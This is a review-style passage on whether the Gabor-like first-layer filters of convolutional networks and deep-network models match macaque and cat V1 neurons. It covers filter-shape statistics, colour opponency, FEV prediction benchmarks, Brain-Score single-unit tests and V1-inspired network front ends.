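Training on motion also produces Gabor-like filters. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning vector representation of local content and matrix representation of local motion*, trained a model on pairs of images in which the second was a slightly warped copy of the first. The model had to reconstruct each image from its filter outputs and predict how those outputs change when the pixels move. Gabor functions explained an average of 96 per cent of the variance in the learned filters. The mean bandwidth was 1.13 octaves, against a median of 1.4 in macaques, and the phases clustered at even and odd symmetry, as in Ringach's data. In a version that used only a band of spatial frequencies, the spread of nx and ny matched the macaque data more closely than sparse coding did, though the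 average Gabor fit dropped to 83 per cent.

A Gabor-like appearance is therefore a weak test of whether a model's filters match simple cells. Models trained for independence, sparseness or motion prediction all pass it, and so do networks trained to classify objects. Filters can also look Gabor-like when their distribution of shapes differs greatly from that of simple cells, as with ICA, because a set of filters with one shape and a set with many can both fit the Gabor formula almost perfectly.

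### Filters from trained networks

The same measurements work on a convolutional network if its first-layer filters are large enough. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional networks popular for object recognition, uses 11 by 11 pixel filters, and the later ResNet designs use 7 by 7. Many other networks use 3 by 3 filters, for which a close fit would mean almost nothing, because a Gabor function has eight parameters and each colour channel has only nine weights to fit.

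Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) wrote in *LGN-CNN* that learned filters had not yet been compared statistically with Ringach's data, and they made that comparison. Their network begins with a single 7 by 7 filter, meant to model the lateral geniculate nucleus, followed by 64 filters of 11 by 11. They trained it on 5,000 greyscale photographs, each shown at five rotations, from ten classes. After training, the single filter was round, with a centre and an opposing surround, and its correlation with the standard formula for geniculate cells was 95 per cent.

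The shape comparison also included an ordinary network trained without the LGN-CNN's extra filter. The mean correlation between the striped filters and their Gabor fits was 71.6 per cent in the ordinary network and 93.5 per cent in the LGN-CNN. The ordinary network's filters were often too wide across the stripes for their length. The LGN-CNN's filters were longer along the stripes, and a line fitted to their measurements had a slope similar to that of the macaque data.

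Part of this improvement may come from how they measured it. They fitted each striped LGN-CNN filter after blending it with the smooth, round one, which removes pixel-level roughness that a Gabor function cannot fit. The blend also ignores the rectification between the two layers, so it only approximates what the second layer computes. The comparison in the plane of nx and ny uses lines fitted to one network of each kind. In a follow-up by Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, training on greyscale versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs again produced a round first filter and then Gabor-like ones. Training on CIFAR-10 does not always produce Gabor-like filters, since *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found colour patches instead of oriented stripes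 in small networks trained on it.

*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) compares training methods more broadly in an appendix. It fits a Gabor function to each first-layer filter in three networks that share AlexNet's first-layer design of 64 filters. The supervised network learned to label photographs in the usual way. The adversarially trained network learned the same task on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. In the third network, the first layer learned without labels or any signal from later layers. It received two altered versions of a small image patch and had to give similar outputs for both, while keeping its individual outputs uncorrelated with one another.

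All three networks learned oriented filters at several scales, but none fully matched V1. The supervised filters tended to have too many fine stripes, with high frequency and narrow bandwidth. The adversarial and layerwise filters had a more realistic number of cycles, but the adversarially trained network had fewer small unoriented filters than the other two. The layerwise filters came closest to Ringach's two phase clusters and to the distribution of nx and ny, including the blob-like cells near the origin, though with some outliers.

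Parthasarathy and colleagues judged these matches from plots, without measuring the distance between distributions, and the method that matched best was their own. They also dropped filters that the Gabor function fitted poorly, which makes all three networks look better than they are. Even so, the supervised network's filters have too many stripes across the envelope, as do those of ICA, sparse coding and the ordinary network in the LGN-CNN study. All three networks used AlexNet's design, so the excess comes from the training method rather than from convolution itself.

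Not all more recent work uses these measures. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the 64 first-layer filters of a ResNet-34 into functional types, including "Gabor-like edge detectors". It supports this classification with correlations between colour channels and between neighbouring pixels, which do not compare the filters with V1 cells.

### Colour filters

Parthasarathy and colleagues converted the filters to greyscale before fitting them, and most of the V1 studies above used black-and-white stimuli. But a first-layer filter can have different weights for red, green and blue. It responds to brightness when the weights agree and to colour differences when they have opposite signs. In *The Shape of Events*, the average correlation between channels in an ordinary ResNet-34 was 0.55, so its filters were far from purely grey.

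Some V1 neurons make similar comparisons. A cone-opponent neuron adds signals from some types of cone (the eye's colour receptors) and subtracts signals from others. A double-opponent neuron also reverses these signs from one part of its receptive field to another, so it responds to a boundary between colours such as red and green, but only weakly to a uniform area of either.

In *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, De and Horwitz describe double-opponent cells as sensitive to colour edges at particular angles and positions, much as simple cells are to edges in brightness. They recorded 98 neurons in two awake monkeys and classed 25 as double-opponent and 26 as simple. For each neuron they adjusted the colours on the two sides of an edge and looked for combinations that gave the same firing rate. If a cell adds its inputs linearly, those combinations fall on a straight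 line. Many double-opponent cells behaved this way, about as consistently as the simple cells did, so a striped colour filter followed by rectification is a fair first model for them. The experiment excluded neurons without at least two distinct subregions, so the results don't show how common uniform colour blobs are.

*Normative theory of visual receptive fields* describes other recordings, by Conway and Livingstone, in which double-opponent cells had approximately circular fields. The choice of stimulus may explain some of the disagreement. Yeh (2017), in *Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1*, mapped 206 units with red-green gratings and with sparse red and green spots, then fitted Gabor functions to both sets of maps. The gratings gave longer fields with more subregions than the spots did. A network's filter has the same weights whatever image it receives,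 so a colour filter could match the V1 data from one mapping method but not the data from another.

Networks also differ in how far their filters separate colour from orientation. Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, trained filters with a rule that uses only the image patch and the units' own responses. Most of the filters were black and white, and many of these were selective for oriented edges, while the colour filters were less selective for orientation. They compared this to a separation in V1, where staining for an enzyme reveals patches of colour-sensitive cells among regions of orientation-selective ones. They thought the filters of AlexNet and ResNet-18 looked very different from their own. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, note that edge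 and colour information are mixed in the first layer of ZFNet, a close relative of AlexNet. When they narrowed the second layer of a network to a few channels, almost all the units in that layer became opponent in both space and colour, and the units in the next layer became non-opponent. Networks without the narrow layer did not show this pattern.

### Time, two eyes and the visual field

Even a perfect match in nx, ny, phase and colour would cover only part of what a simple cell does, because its response changes over time. Each of Ringach's maps shows the receptive field only at the delay where it was strongest (74 milliseconds in one cell and 56 in another). The study excluded cells whose phase drifted by more than 20° around that delay, most of which prefer one direction of motion. A filter that works on a still photograph cannot reproduce this drift. The model of Gao and colleagues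 represents motion, but with separate matrices that act on the filter outputs.

Ringach also covered one eye and stimulated the other. Many V1 neurons receive signals from both eyes, and small differences between the two eyes' images carry information about depth. A standard network takes a single image as input. Gao and colleagues left filters for two eyes to future work.

The third omission comes from convolution, which applies the same filters, at one size, across the whole image, whereas receptive fields in V1 grow steadily larger from the centre of gaze towards the periphery. Grinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing of weights is not biological. *FOVI* (2026) samples the image densely at the centre and sparsely outside it, and the resulting networks have receptive fields that grow with distance from the centre, as those of primates do. The shape comparisons could not have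 detected this difference because nx and ny do not depend on size.

### Why first layers learn such filters

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found evidence against the idea that networks learn these filters because they help with recognising objects. They measured how sensitive a whole first layer is to each of the main patterns of variation in small image patches, from coarse to fine, and called the result its energy profile. Networks that started from different random weights ended with almost identical profiles (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), which peaked at intermediate spatial frequencies. Correlations between the profiles of VGG11 and ResNet-18, which have different designs, were 0.80 to 0.92.

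Chowers and Weiss ran two experiments to test how the profile relates to the task. They first froze the first layer at random values, and deep networks performed about as well as before. They then trained networks on random labels, which left no real object categories to learn, and the profile was nearly the same as with true labels (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96).

For a simplified network without nonlinearities they derived the profile mathematically. Up to a constant, and ignoring the starting weights, the sensitivity to pattern i after t training steps is

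eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of the pattern in the training images and η is the size of each training step. Suppose a coarse pattern has strength 10, a medium one 1 and a fine one 0.1, with η = 0.005. After 1,000 steps the sensitivities are 0.10, 0.99 and 0.49, so the medium pattern wins. The network has already turned down the strong coarse pattern and has not yet caught up with the weak fine one. With unlimited training, sensitivity becomes proportional to 1/λᵢ. This is called whitening, and it removes the correlations between nearby points in an image. The formula had correlations of 0.90 or more with the profiles of real networks, including ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Chowers and Weiss deliberately made the labels depend on the strength of one pattern, the profiles for true and random labels no longer matched.

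The derivation explains which frequencies a first layer covers, but not why its filters have stripes. Mixing the filters by any rotation leaves the energy profile unchanged, but could turn a set of Gabor functions into shapeless patterns. Something else must therefore select localised, oriented filters. Sparse coding and ICA are candidates because they require more than the removal of correlations. Chowers and Weiss also did not study adversarial or layerwise training, which changed the frequencies in the AlexNet comparison.

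This suggests that the images, rather than the task, explain the resemblance between network filters and V1 cells. Photographs have strong coarse structure and weak fine structure, and animals see scenes with the same statistics. Learning that reduces redundancy in such input can produce filters with similar frequencies in a cortex and a network, even if their learning rules and goals differ. The filters of Grinberg and colleagues, which were learned without labels, support this reading. A simple classifier built on them misclassified 27.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 27.1 per cent for a network of the same size that had learned its filters from the labels.

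## Predicting V1 responses to natural images

Comparing filter shapes leaves out every step after the filter. To test a model of the whole process from pixels to spikes, physiologists show an animal many images, fit the model to a neuron's responses to most of them, and check how well it predicts the responses to the rest.

### The fraction of explainable variance explained

A V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same image appears, and no model that works from the image alone can predict that variation. The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEV) takes it out of the score:

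FEV = 1 − (MSE − σ²) / (V − σ²)

Here V is the variance of the neuron's spike counts over all images and repeats, σ² is the variance across repeats of the same image, averaged over images, and MSE is the model's mean squared error on the held-out images. The difference V − σ² is the variance that the image can explain.

Suppose V = 10 and σ² = 7, so the image accounts for 3 of the 10 units. A model with an error of 8.5 has an FEV of 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5, although it explains only 15 per cent of the total variance. A perfect model would still have an error of 7, which gives an FEV of 1. Always guessing the neuron's average count gives an error of 10 and an FEV of 0, and any larger error gives a negative FEV.

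### The 2019 comparison in macaques

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, used this measure to compare older models of V1 with deep networks. They isolated 262 V1 neurons in two awake macaques and kept the 166 for which the image explained at least 15 per cent of the response variance. The image explained an average of only 28.5 per cent of the variance in those 166 neurons, so the noise in the worked example is typical.

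Cadena and colleagues showed the monkeys 1,450 greyscale photographs and four synthesized textures made from each one. The textures ranged from near-noise, which matched the photograph only in its finest local statistics, to images that looked almost natural. The monkeys held their gaze on a small target while the images appeared over the neurons' receptive fields. Each image covered 2° of the visual field and lasted 60 milliseconds, with no gap before the next. The researchers counted the spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after each image appeared. Feedback from higher areas takes longer to build up, so these counts mostly reflect signals travelling forward from the eye. The counts can therefore be compared fairly with a feedforward network, but they leave out the later part of V1's response.

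The deep network was VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers and had learned to name the main object in ImageNet photographs. For each image x, Cadena and colleagues took the outputs Φ(x) of one layer and fitted a set of weights w and a constant b to each neuron:

firing rate = exp(w · Φ(x) + b)

They repeated this for every layer. The fifth layer, conv3_1, supplies 25,600 outputs per image, far more than there were images, so an unconstrained model would mostly fit noise. Penalties pushed most weights to zero, made the rest vary smoothly across space, and favoured a few feature types. Without these penalties, the FEV for conv3_1 dropped from 52 to 33 per cent.

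VGG-19 was compared with three other models: a linear-nonlinear model with a single filter per neuron; a convolutional network that learned all its weights from the recorded neurons, without object labels; and a Gabor filter bank. The bank had 72 pairs of filters (three sizes, three spatial frequencies and eight orientations), repeated over a grid of positions. Each pair had an even-symmetric filter with output E and an odd-symmetric filter with output O, and also gave the "energy" E² + O². As a grating drifts past, E follows a cosine and O a sine. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the energy hardly changes, so it behaves like a complex cell. The Gabor model predicted the firing rate by applying a fixed nonlinearity to a weighted sum of E, O and the energy.

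| Model | Average FEV |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear model | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | about 31% |
| One-layer network fitted to the neurons | 34.5% |
| Gabor filter bank with energy terms | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network fitted to the neurons | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer (conv3_1) | 51.6% |

The best network captured 35.3 percentage points more of the explainable variance than the linear-nonlinear model. The Gabor filter bank achieved 29.3 points, or 83 per cent, of that gain, and deep features added the other 6. This 6-point difference is statistically reliable across the 166 neurons, but it is small compared with the half of the explainable variance that every model missed.

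The linear-nonlinear model does so badly partly because few of the neurons were close to ideal simple cells. Cadena and colleagues estimated how simple or complex each neuron was by showing Gabor patches of varying phase to the network they had fitted to it. On their index, where 1 is a perfectly simple cell and 0 a perfectly complex one, only 16 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.3. The Gabor bank's advantage over the single filter was larger for the more complex cells, as expected from its energy terms.

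The networks' extra gain over the Gabor bank was unrelated to a cell's place on this axis or to how sharply it was tuned for orientation. Simple and complex cells both seem to have whatever property the bank lacks. Cadena and colleagues suggest it could be divisive normalization, in which a cell's response is divided by the activity of neighbouring cells, but they did not test this. They could also have missed a subtler relation, because the index comes from a fitted network that misses half the variance.

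They also concluded that training on object recognition helps to explain V1, but the evidence for this is weaker. The network fitted directly to the neurons did almost as well without any labels, and the comparison did not include an untrained VGG-19, which would have separated the effect of training from that of architecture. VGG-19's one clear advantage was that it needed only a fifth of the images to reach its full score, while the fitted network got noticeably worse with so few. Features learned from photographs are evidently a good starting point when recordings are short.

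Cadena and colleagues were surprised to find that models fitted only to the near-noise textures predicted responses to photographs about as well as models fitted to photographs. The objects in a scene apparently matter little for neurons with receptive fields this small.

### Filter size and depth

VGG-19's first layer scored only about 31 per cent, well below the Gabor bank. Its filters are 3 by 3 pixels, too small to hold a Gabor pattern, so the low score is not evidence against Gabor-like first-layer filters. At the resolution Cadena and colleagues used, three pixels span about 0.09° of the visual field, while a unit in conv3_1 covers about 0.68°, roughly the size they expected for these neurons' receptive fields.

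The fitted weights can add up many small first-layer outputs, but rectification has already discarded the negative ones, so the sum is not equivalent to one large filter. Each further layer in VGG-19 adds a nonlinear step and enlarges the receptive field, and either change could cause a rise in FEV from the first layer to the fifth. A fairer test of the first layer would use a network such as AlexNet, whose 11 by 11 filters do look like V1 receptive fields.

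To test whether the result depended on image size, Cadena and colleagues rescaled the images by factors of 0.67 and 1.5 and repeated the fits for the layers around conv3_1. The best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields were about the right size. The highest score overall still came from conv3_1 at the original resolution, but conv2_2, one layer earlier, came close when the images were smaller.

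This rules out the possibility that conv3_1 predicted responses best only because of one arbitrary choice of resolution. It does not separate the effect of receptive field size from that of depth for the first layer. For a 3-pixel filter to cover 0.68°, the images would have to be shrunk until the models' input was about five pixels wide, which would leave too little detail to predict responses.

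### How many stages V1 needs

Cadena and colleagues concluded from these scores that neuroscientists should revise the view of V1 as a Gabor filter bank, because their best models needed at least four nonlinear steps. Among the networks they fitted directly to the neurons, those with three or more convolutional layers did better than those with one or two.

A separate experiment from the same year suggested that fewer layers are enough. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) fitted networks to the responses of 355 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques that viewed 270 natural images 20 times each. Networks with two convolutional layers predicted the responses best, and adding a third layer did not help. Conv3_1 was again the best of the VGG layers they tried, although they used VGG-16, which is slightly shallower than VGG-19.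 Their own two-layer network outperformed conv3_1, a bank of Gabor-like wavelets and a sparse-coding model, for which predicting responses is a harder test than matching filter shapes.

Kindel and colleagues found an average noise-corrected correlation of 0.56 between predicted and measured firing rates. The correlation rose to 0.68 when they included only the most reliable neurons, so scores from studies that select neurons differently are hard to compare. The study also used only 270 images, which may have been too few for a deeper network to show an advantage.

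Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, avoided the problem of comparing different neurons by using Cadena's recordings. They fitted a four-layer network to the same 166 neurons, then removed parts until the score began to drop. Two convolutional layers reached an FEV of 0.56, the same as four. They report that Cadena's best model scores 0.50 on these data, slightly below the published 51.6 per cent, but the two-layer network scores higher than both figures.

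They could also cut the first layer to 16 filters with little loss. These filters were Gabor-like or centre-surround, with a range of sizes and spatial frequencies. When one network modelled all the neurons, the second layer still needed 320 channels. When Du and colleagues gave each neuron its own second layer on top of the same 16 filters, the monkey neurons needed only 7 channels each on average, and the FEV stayed at 0.56. This suggests that the neurons share a small set of filters that can be combined in many ways, and that each neuron uses only a few of those combinations.

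Filter size is again a likely reason that Cadena's fitted networks needed a third layer. Their later layers used 3 by 3 filters, whereas the second layer of Du and colleagues' network used 9 by 9 filters after a pooling step, so it could combine features over a much wider area. Such choices also mattered a lot for the mouse recordings in the same study. An earlier standard network needed three layers to get close to its best score on those recordings, and Du and colleagues traced most of the difference to the area over which each neuron's readout could pool.

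Those recordings came from six mice. A microscope tracked fluorescent signals of neural activity while the mice saw more than 30,000 images each, and 14,504 neurons responded reliably enough to include. The scores were:

| Model of mouse V1 | Average FEV |
|---|---|
| One simple and one complex Gabor unit per neuron | 0.21 |
| Linear-nonlinear model | 0.31 |
| One convolutional layer | 0.61 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.71 |
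| Four convolutional layers | 0.73 |

With the larger data set, which has several times as many images, the third and fourth layers together added only 0.02. This addresses the objection that the 7,250 images behind the monkey result may be too few to train four layers properly.

The lowest-scoring model gave each mouse neuron its single best Gabor filter, in a simple and a complex version. It explained only 0.21 of the explainable variance, even though these neurons had Gabor-like linear receptive fields. A neuron's linear receptive field can therefore resemble a Gabor filter even when a single-Gabor model predicts its responses poorly. This score does not show how well a Gabor filter bank would perform, because a bank can use many filters to predict each neuron's responses.

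The evidence still supports the 2019 claim that a single filter with a fixed nonlinearity predicts V1 responses to photographs poorly, and that learned networks do better than the Gabor bank Cadena and colleagues built. But it no longer supports the claim that four or more nonlinear steps are needed. The Gabor bank is one layer of filters followed by a weighted sum, and the best model of these neurons adds one more layer between them. The gap in performance also depends on the choice of bank, since a Gabor model constrained by physiological data does better than Cadena's version.

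Du and colleagues predict that the first layer of their model, which has 16 filters, may resemble the lateral geniculate nucleus, and that the second layer may resemble V1. This fits the centre-surround filters well but the Gabor-like ones less well, because geniculate cells mostly have round receptive fields. If the prediction is right, a filter in a model's first layer can look like a simple cell without corresponding to one.

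### Cells selective for complex patterns

Some V1 neurons respond weakly to any bar or grating but strongly to a corner, a curve or a cross. In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues modelled such cells in the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns rather than photographs. They called a neuron "higher-order" if its strongest response to bars and gratings was less than half its strongest response to the other patterns.

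A small network with one convolutional layer, fitted to each neuron separately, outperformed Gabor models and generalized linear models (regressions on the pixels or on simple transformations of them). In one monkey, it outperformed the generalized linear models by 34 per cent for orientation-tuned neurons and 52 per cent for higher-order ones. Each Gabor model had at most three components, which made it a weaker baseline than a full filter bank.

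Zhang and colleagues then examined which parts of the network produced its advantage. The most important were convolution and a threshold that discards weak or negative filter outputs, which worked better than the squaring used in the energy model. Adding a second convolutional layer brought no significant benefit, and the best networks still explained only about half of the explainable variance. The single layer here does not contradict the two layers that Du and colleagues needed, because responses to plain geometric patterns may be easier to model than responses to photographs.

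The upper layers of V1 may also differ from the rest, and only 18 per cent of the neurons that Cadena and colleagues recorded came from those layers. With a larger share of upper-layer neurons, the gap in prediction accuracy between the Gabor bank and the convolutional networks might have been wider.

### Gabor shapes from natural images

Jones and Palmer mapped simple cells with spots and gratings, which leaves open whether photographs would give the same receptive field shapes. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) used cats' responses to thousands of natural images. Its model applies one filter at many positions, passes the outputs through a rectifier, and sums them under a Gaussian window. One fitted number controls what the rectifier does with negative outputs. If they pass through unchanged, the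 model reduces to the linear-nonlinear model of a simple cell. If the rectifier removes them or reverses their sign, the sum depends much less on where an edge falls, as in a complex cell.

Gabor functions fitted most of the resulting filters well, so the shape is not an artefact of artificial stimuli. Many filters also had no orientation, similar to the blob-like fields that Ringach found in macaques. The fitted number varied continuously from cell to cell, with no clear division between simple and complex cells. Complex-like cells gave less repeatable responses, and if macaques are similar, the 15 per cent threshold in the study by Cadena and colleagues would have excluded complex cells more often than simple ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues allowed each cell only one filter shape, so their fits cannot show whether a cell combines several.

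In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a deep network fitted to 438 macaque V1 neurons to find, among 1.2 million photographs, the 15 that drove each model neuron most strongly. A language model then summarised captions of those photographs without being told what V1 neurons prefer. The summaries mostly described oriented edges, spatial frequency and whether the feature was light or dark, the same properties a Gabor function specifies.

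To check the summaries, Lad and colleagues generated new images from them and adjusted the images' position, size and angle. For 96 per cent of the neurons, the best of these images produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs, compared with 8 per cent for random images adjusted in the same way. The features that suppress a neuron were much harder to describe. The fitted network predicted all of these responses, and no monkey saw the generated images.

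## Brain-Score and the tuning of single units

Brain-Score is a public platform that tests every model on the same neurons and images, with the same scoring rules. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Brain-Score*. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) argued for combining experiments from many laboratories into one suite, so that a model has to explain them all.

Brain-Score compares networks with human behaviour and with recordings from several visual areas. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) lists separate scores for V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area important for recognising objects. According to Brain-Score's code page, researchers can run only some of the tests on their own computers and must submit a model to get its other scores. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained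 Deep Learning Architecture* (Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler, 2023) describes the V1 score as the average of two tests. One measures how well a layer predicts the responses of V1 neurons to images, and the other whether the layer's units are tuned like V1 neurons.

### The predictivity benchmark

The predictivity test uses recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons from a 2013 study of how V1 and V2 respond to texture. The 315 images are naturalistic textures and noise patterns. Each noise pattern has the same mix of orientations and spatial frequencies as a texture but lacks its finer structure. The monkeys saw each image 20 times, and the benchmark averages each neuron's responses to it.

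To score a layer, Brain-Score runs the images through the network and collects the outputs of the layer's units. A layer can have millions of units, but there are only 315 images, so Brain-Score uses partial least squares regression. This compresses the units' outputs into 25 weighted sums, chosen because they vary with the neural responses from image to image. A weighted combination of these sums then predicts each neuron's response. Brain-Score fits the weights on nine tenths of the images, predicts responses to the remaining tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted responses to every image.

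The last step corrects for noise in the recordings. Suppose a neuron's average responses in one half of the repeats correlate at 0.67 with those in the other half. A standard adjustment for using only half the data, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.80. If the model's predictions correlate at 0.60 with the recorded responses, the corrected score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Squaring it gives the explained variance, 0.56. The benchmark takes the median over neurons. Like FEV, this score allows for trial-to-trial noise, but the two measures are not interchangeable because errors in the average and overall scale of the predictions do not affect a correlation.

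In the 2018 Brain-Score ranking, networks that recognised objects more accurately tended to have higher overall scores, although the relation weakened at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. For V1 and V2, however, Parthasarathy and colleagues report no correlation, or a slightly negative one, between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts neural responses.

### What regression can hide

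A layer can predict V1 responses well even if none of its units resembles a V1 neuron. For example, if a layer contains only units with round, unoriented receptive fields, regression can add up a row of them to predict much of an oriented simple cell's response, as in Hubel and Wiesel's wiring scheme. The orientation tuning would then come from the regression weights, so recording from the units one at a time would not reveal it.

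Regression also obscures choices that a model of V1 should specify, such as the size of the network's input in degrees of visual angle. A filter with a period of ten pixels responds best to 2.8 cycles per degree if the network's 224-pixel input covers 8°, and to 5.6 if it covers 4°. Regression can partly make up for a wrong choice because it takes a weighted sum of units with many different frequencies.

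### Recording from network units

In 2021 Tiago Marques, Martin Schrimpf and James DiCarlo tested network units much as physiologists test cells. They used 13 trained networks, including AlexNet, several ResNets and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each network they tried four input sizes, between 4° and 10°, and a range of early and intermediate layers, which gave 736 candidate models of V1.

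They located each unit's receptive field with small gratings, then presented larger gratings, textures and noise. From the responses they calculated 22 properties that earlier studies had measured in macaques. Four of them show the range:

- Circular variance measures how broadly a cell responds across orientations. It is 0 for a cell that responds to one orientation only and 1 for a cell that responds equally to all.
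- The F1/F0 ratio compares the fluctuation in a cell's response to a drifting grating with its average response. Simple cells have high ratios and complex cells have low ones.
- The surround suppression index measures how far the response drops when a grating extends beyond the receptive field.
- The texture modulation index measures how much more strongly a cell responds to textures than to matching noise.

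Marques and colleagues did not pair units with neurons or fit any regression weights. They drew a random sample of units from each layer, as many as the original study had recorded cells, and compared the two distributions. For each property they found the largest gap between the cumulative curves and rescaled it so that 1 was the largest gap possible. The score was

(1 − D₁) / (1 − D₂),

where D₁ is the gap between model and macaque, and D₂ is the gap they would expect between two repeats of the same macaque experiment. If D₁ = 0.28 and D₂ = 0.10, the score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. They averaged the scores within seven groups of properties, such as orientation tuning and receptive field size, and then across the groups.

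The only adjustment to each layer was to convert its outputs to spikes per second so that the median baseline and median peak response matched those in macaques. Choosing the best of 736 candidates is also a mild form of fitting, but it gives a layer far less freedom than thousands of regression weights.

They ran two Gabor models through the same tests. One was the filter bank from Cadena and colleagues' study. The other had Gabor filters with parameters set from physiological data, plus simple-cell and complex-cell nonlinearities and divisive normalization.

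| Model | Composite property score | Average predictivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor model constrained by physiological data | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | at most 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Best standard network | at most 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Cadena's Gabor filter bank | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The highest property score for any network layer was 0.81. The predictivity column combines several ways of comparing a layer with the 102 neurons, including regression.

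Many network layers did better than Cadena's filter bank, consistent with the 2019 result, but none had a higher property score than the constrained Gabor model. The gap between the two Gabor models is larger than the gap between either one and the best network layer. Part of the apparent weakness of Gabor filters in 2019 therefore came from the parameters and normalization of Cadena's bank.

The constrained model has an advantage on orientation and spatial frequency in this test, because its designers used data on V1 tuning to build it. The parts of its high composite score that depend on properties the filters do not set directly, such as responses to texture, are more informative.

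### Why the two rankings differ

The adversarially trained network had the highest predictivity, while the constrained Gabor model had the highest property score. The difference in predictivity is small, 0.43 against 0.40, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. Across all 736 layers, the composite property score correlated at 0.61 with predictivity from regression. The correlation was still 0.50 when each neuron was predicted from its single best unit alone. Layers with realistic tuning tend to predict V1 better, but correlations of this size allow many exceptions.

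One reason is that regression can compensate for poor tuning. If a layer's units respond to too wide a range of orientations, a weighted sum can subtract the responses of some units from those of others to produce a narrower response. The property test measures each unit's response without combining units.

The property test can also miss errors that affect predictions, because it mostly compares one property at a time. A layer could have the right proportions of vertical units and fine-striped units, yet have no units that are both. It would score well on both properties and still predict some neurons badly. Marques and colleagues did not establish which of these effects put the adversarially trained network ahead.

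### Surround suppression and conflicting properties

Physiologists usually attribute surround suppression to connections within V1 and to feedback from higher areas. Marques and colleagues found it in networks where signals only travel forward, and it was stronger in deeper layers. A unit in a later layer can produce the effect by giving negative weights to earlier units that cover the surrounding area. Surround suppression in a network is therefore not evidence that the network has circuits like those of V1.

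For each of the 22 properties, at least one layer scored above 0.9, but no layer matched them all. Layers that matched the preferred grating size tended to do worse on one of the texture measures, with a correlation of −0.59 between the two scores. Receptive field size was most realistic at different depths and input sizes than texture modulation was. Networks of this type can apparently produce every property that Marques and colleagues measured, but the properties are spread over several layers, whereas V1 has them all in one area.

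Networks with a more realistic V1 layer also made errors more like people's when naming objects in images. The correlation was 0.79 across 52 models, much higher than the correlation between V1 predictivity and the same behaviour. Those 52 models were 13 networks at four input sizes, so they provide less independent evidence than 52 separate networks would. Networks with better orientation tuning tended to behave slightly less like people.

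### Networks with built-in V1 mechanisms

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that networks with a more V1-like layer were harder to fool with adversarial images. They then replaced the early part of ordinary networks with a fixed model of V1 and called the hybrids VOneNets.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end as a bank of Gabor filters with orientations, spatial frequencies and sizes drawn at random from distributions measured in V1. Half of its 512 channels behave like simple cells and half like complex cells, and random noise simulates the variability of spikes. Training changes only the layers after the front end.

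The constrained Gabor model gives the best indication of how well the front end matches V1. It has a property score of 0.90 and a predictivity of 0.40, but it also includes divisive normalization. According to the DiCarlo Lab, VOneNets keep high accuracy on ImageNet. On a combined test of adversarial attacks and image corruptions, they outperformed the original networks by 18 per cent and the best existing methods by 3 per cent. A fixed Gabor layer can therefore support object recognition, but its designers built in its similarity to V1, so that similarity does not show what a network would learn by itself.

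Pogoncheff and colleagues instead added mechanisms to a ResNet-50 and let training set the weights. They used four:

- Centre-surround filters subtract a broad Gaussian from a narrow one.
- Local receptive fields give each position its own filter weights, without the sharing that defines convolution.
- Tuned normalization divides each unit's output by one plus a weighted sum of other channels at the same position.
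- Cortical magnification samples the middle of the image more densely than the edges.

They trained every version on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet accuracy | Predictivity | Properties | V1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.3% | 0.295 | 0.805 | 0.550 |
| With cortical magnification only | 54.8% | 0.370 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| With all four mechanisms | 55.1% | 0.357 | 0.852 | 0.605 |
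| Standard, adversarially trained | 55.5% | 0.352 | 0.809 | 0.581 |
| All four, adversarially trained | 44.8% | 0.430 | 0.829 | 0.629 |

The best previous scores on the platform were 0.409 for predictivity, 0.816 for properties and 0.594 overall, each from a different model. The last network in the table exceeded all three but was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. Without adversarial training, much of the loss in accuracy comes from cortical magnification, which undersamples objects away from the centre. Averaging the network's outputs over five crops of each image raised the accuracy of the version with all four mechanisms from 55.1 to 59.9 per cent without changing its V1 scores.

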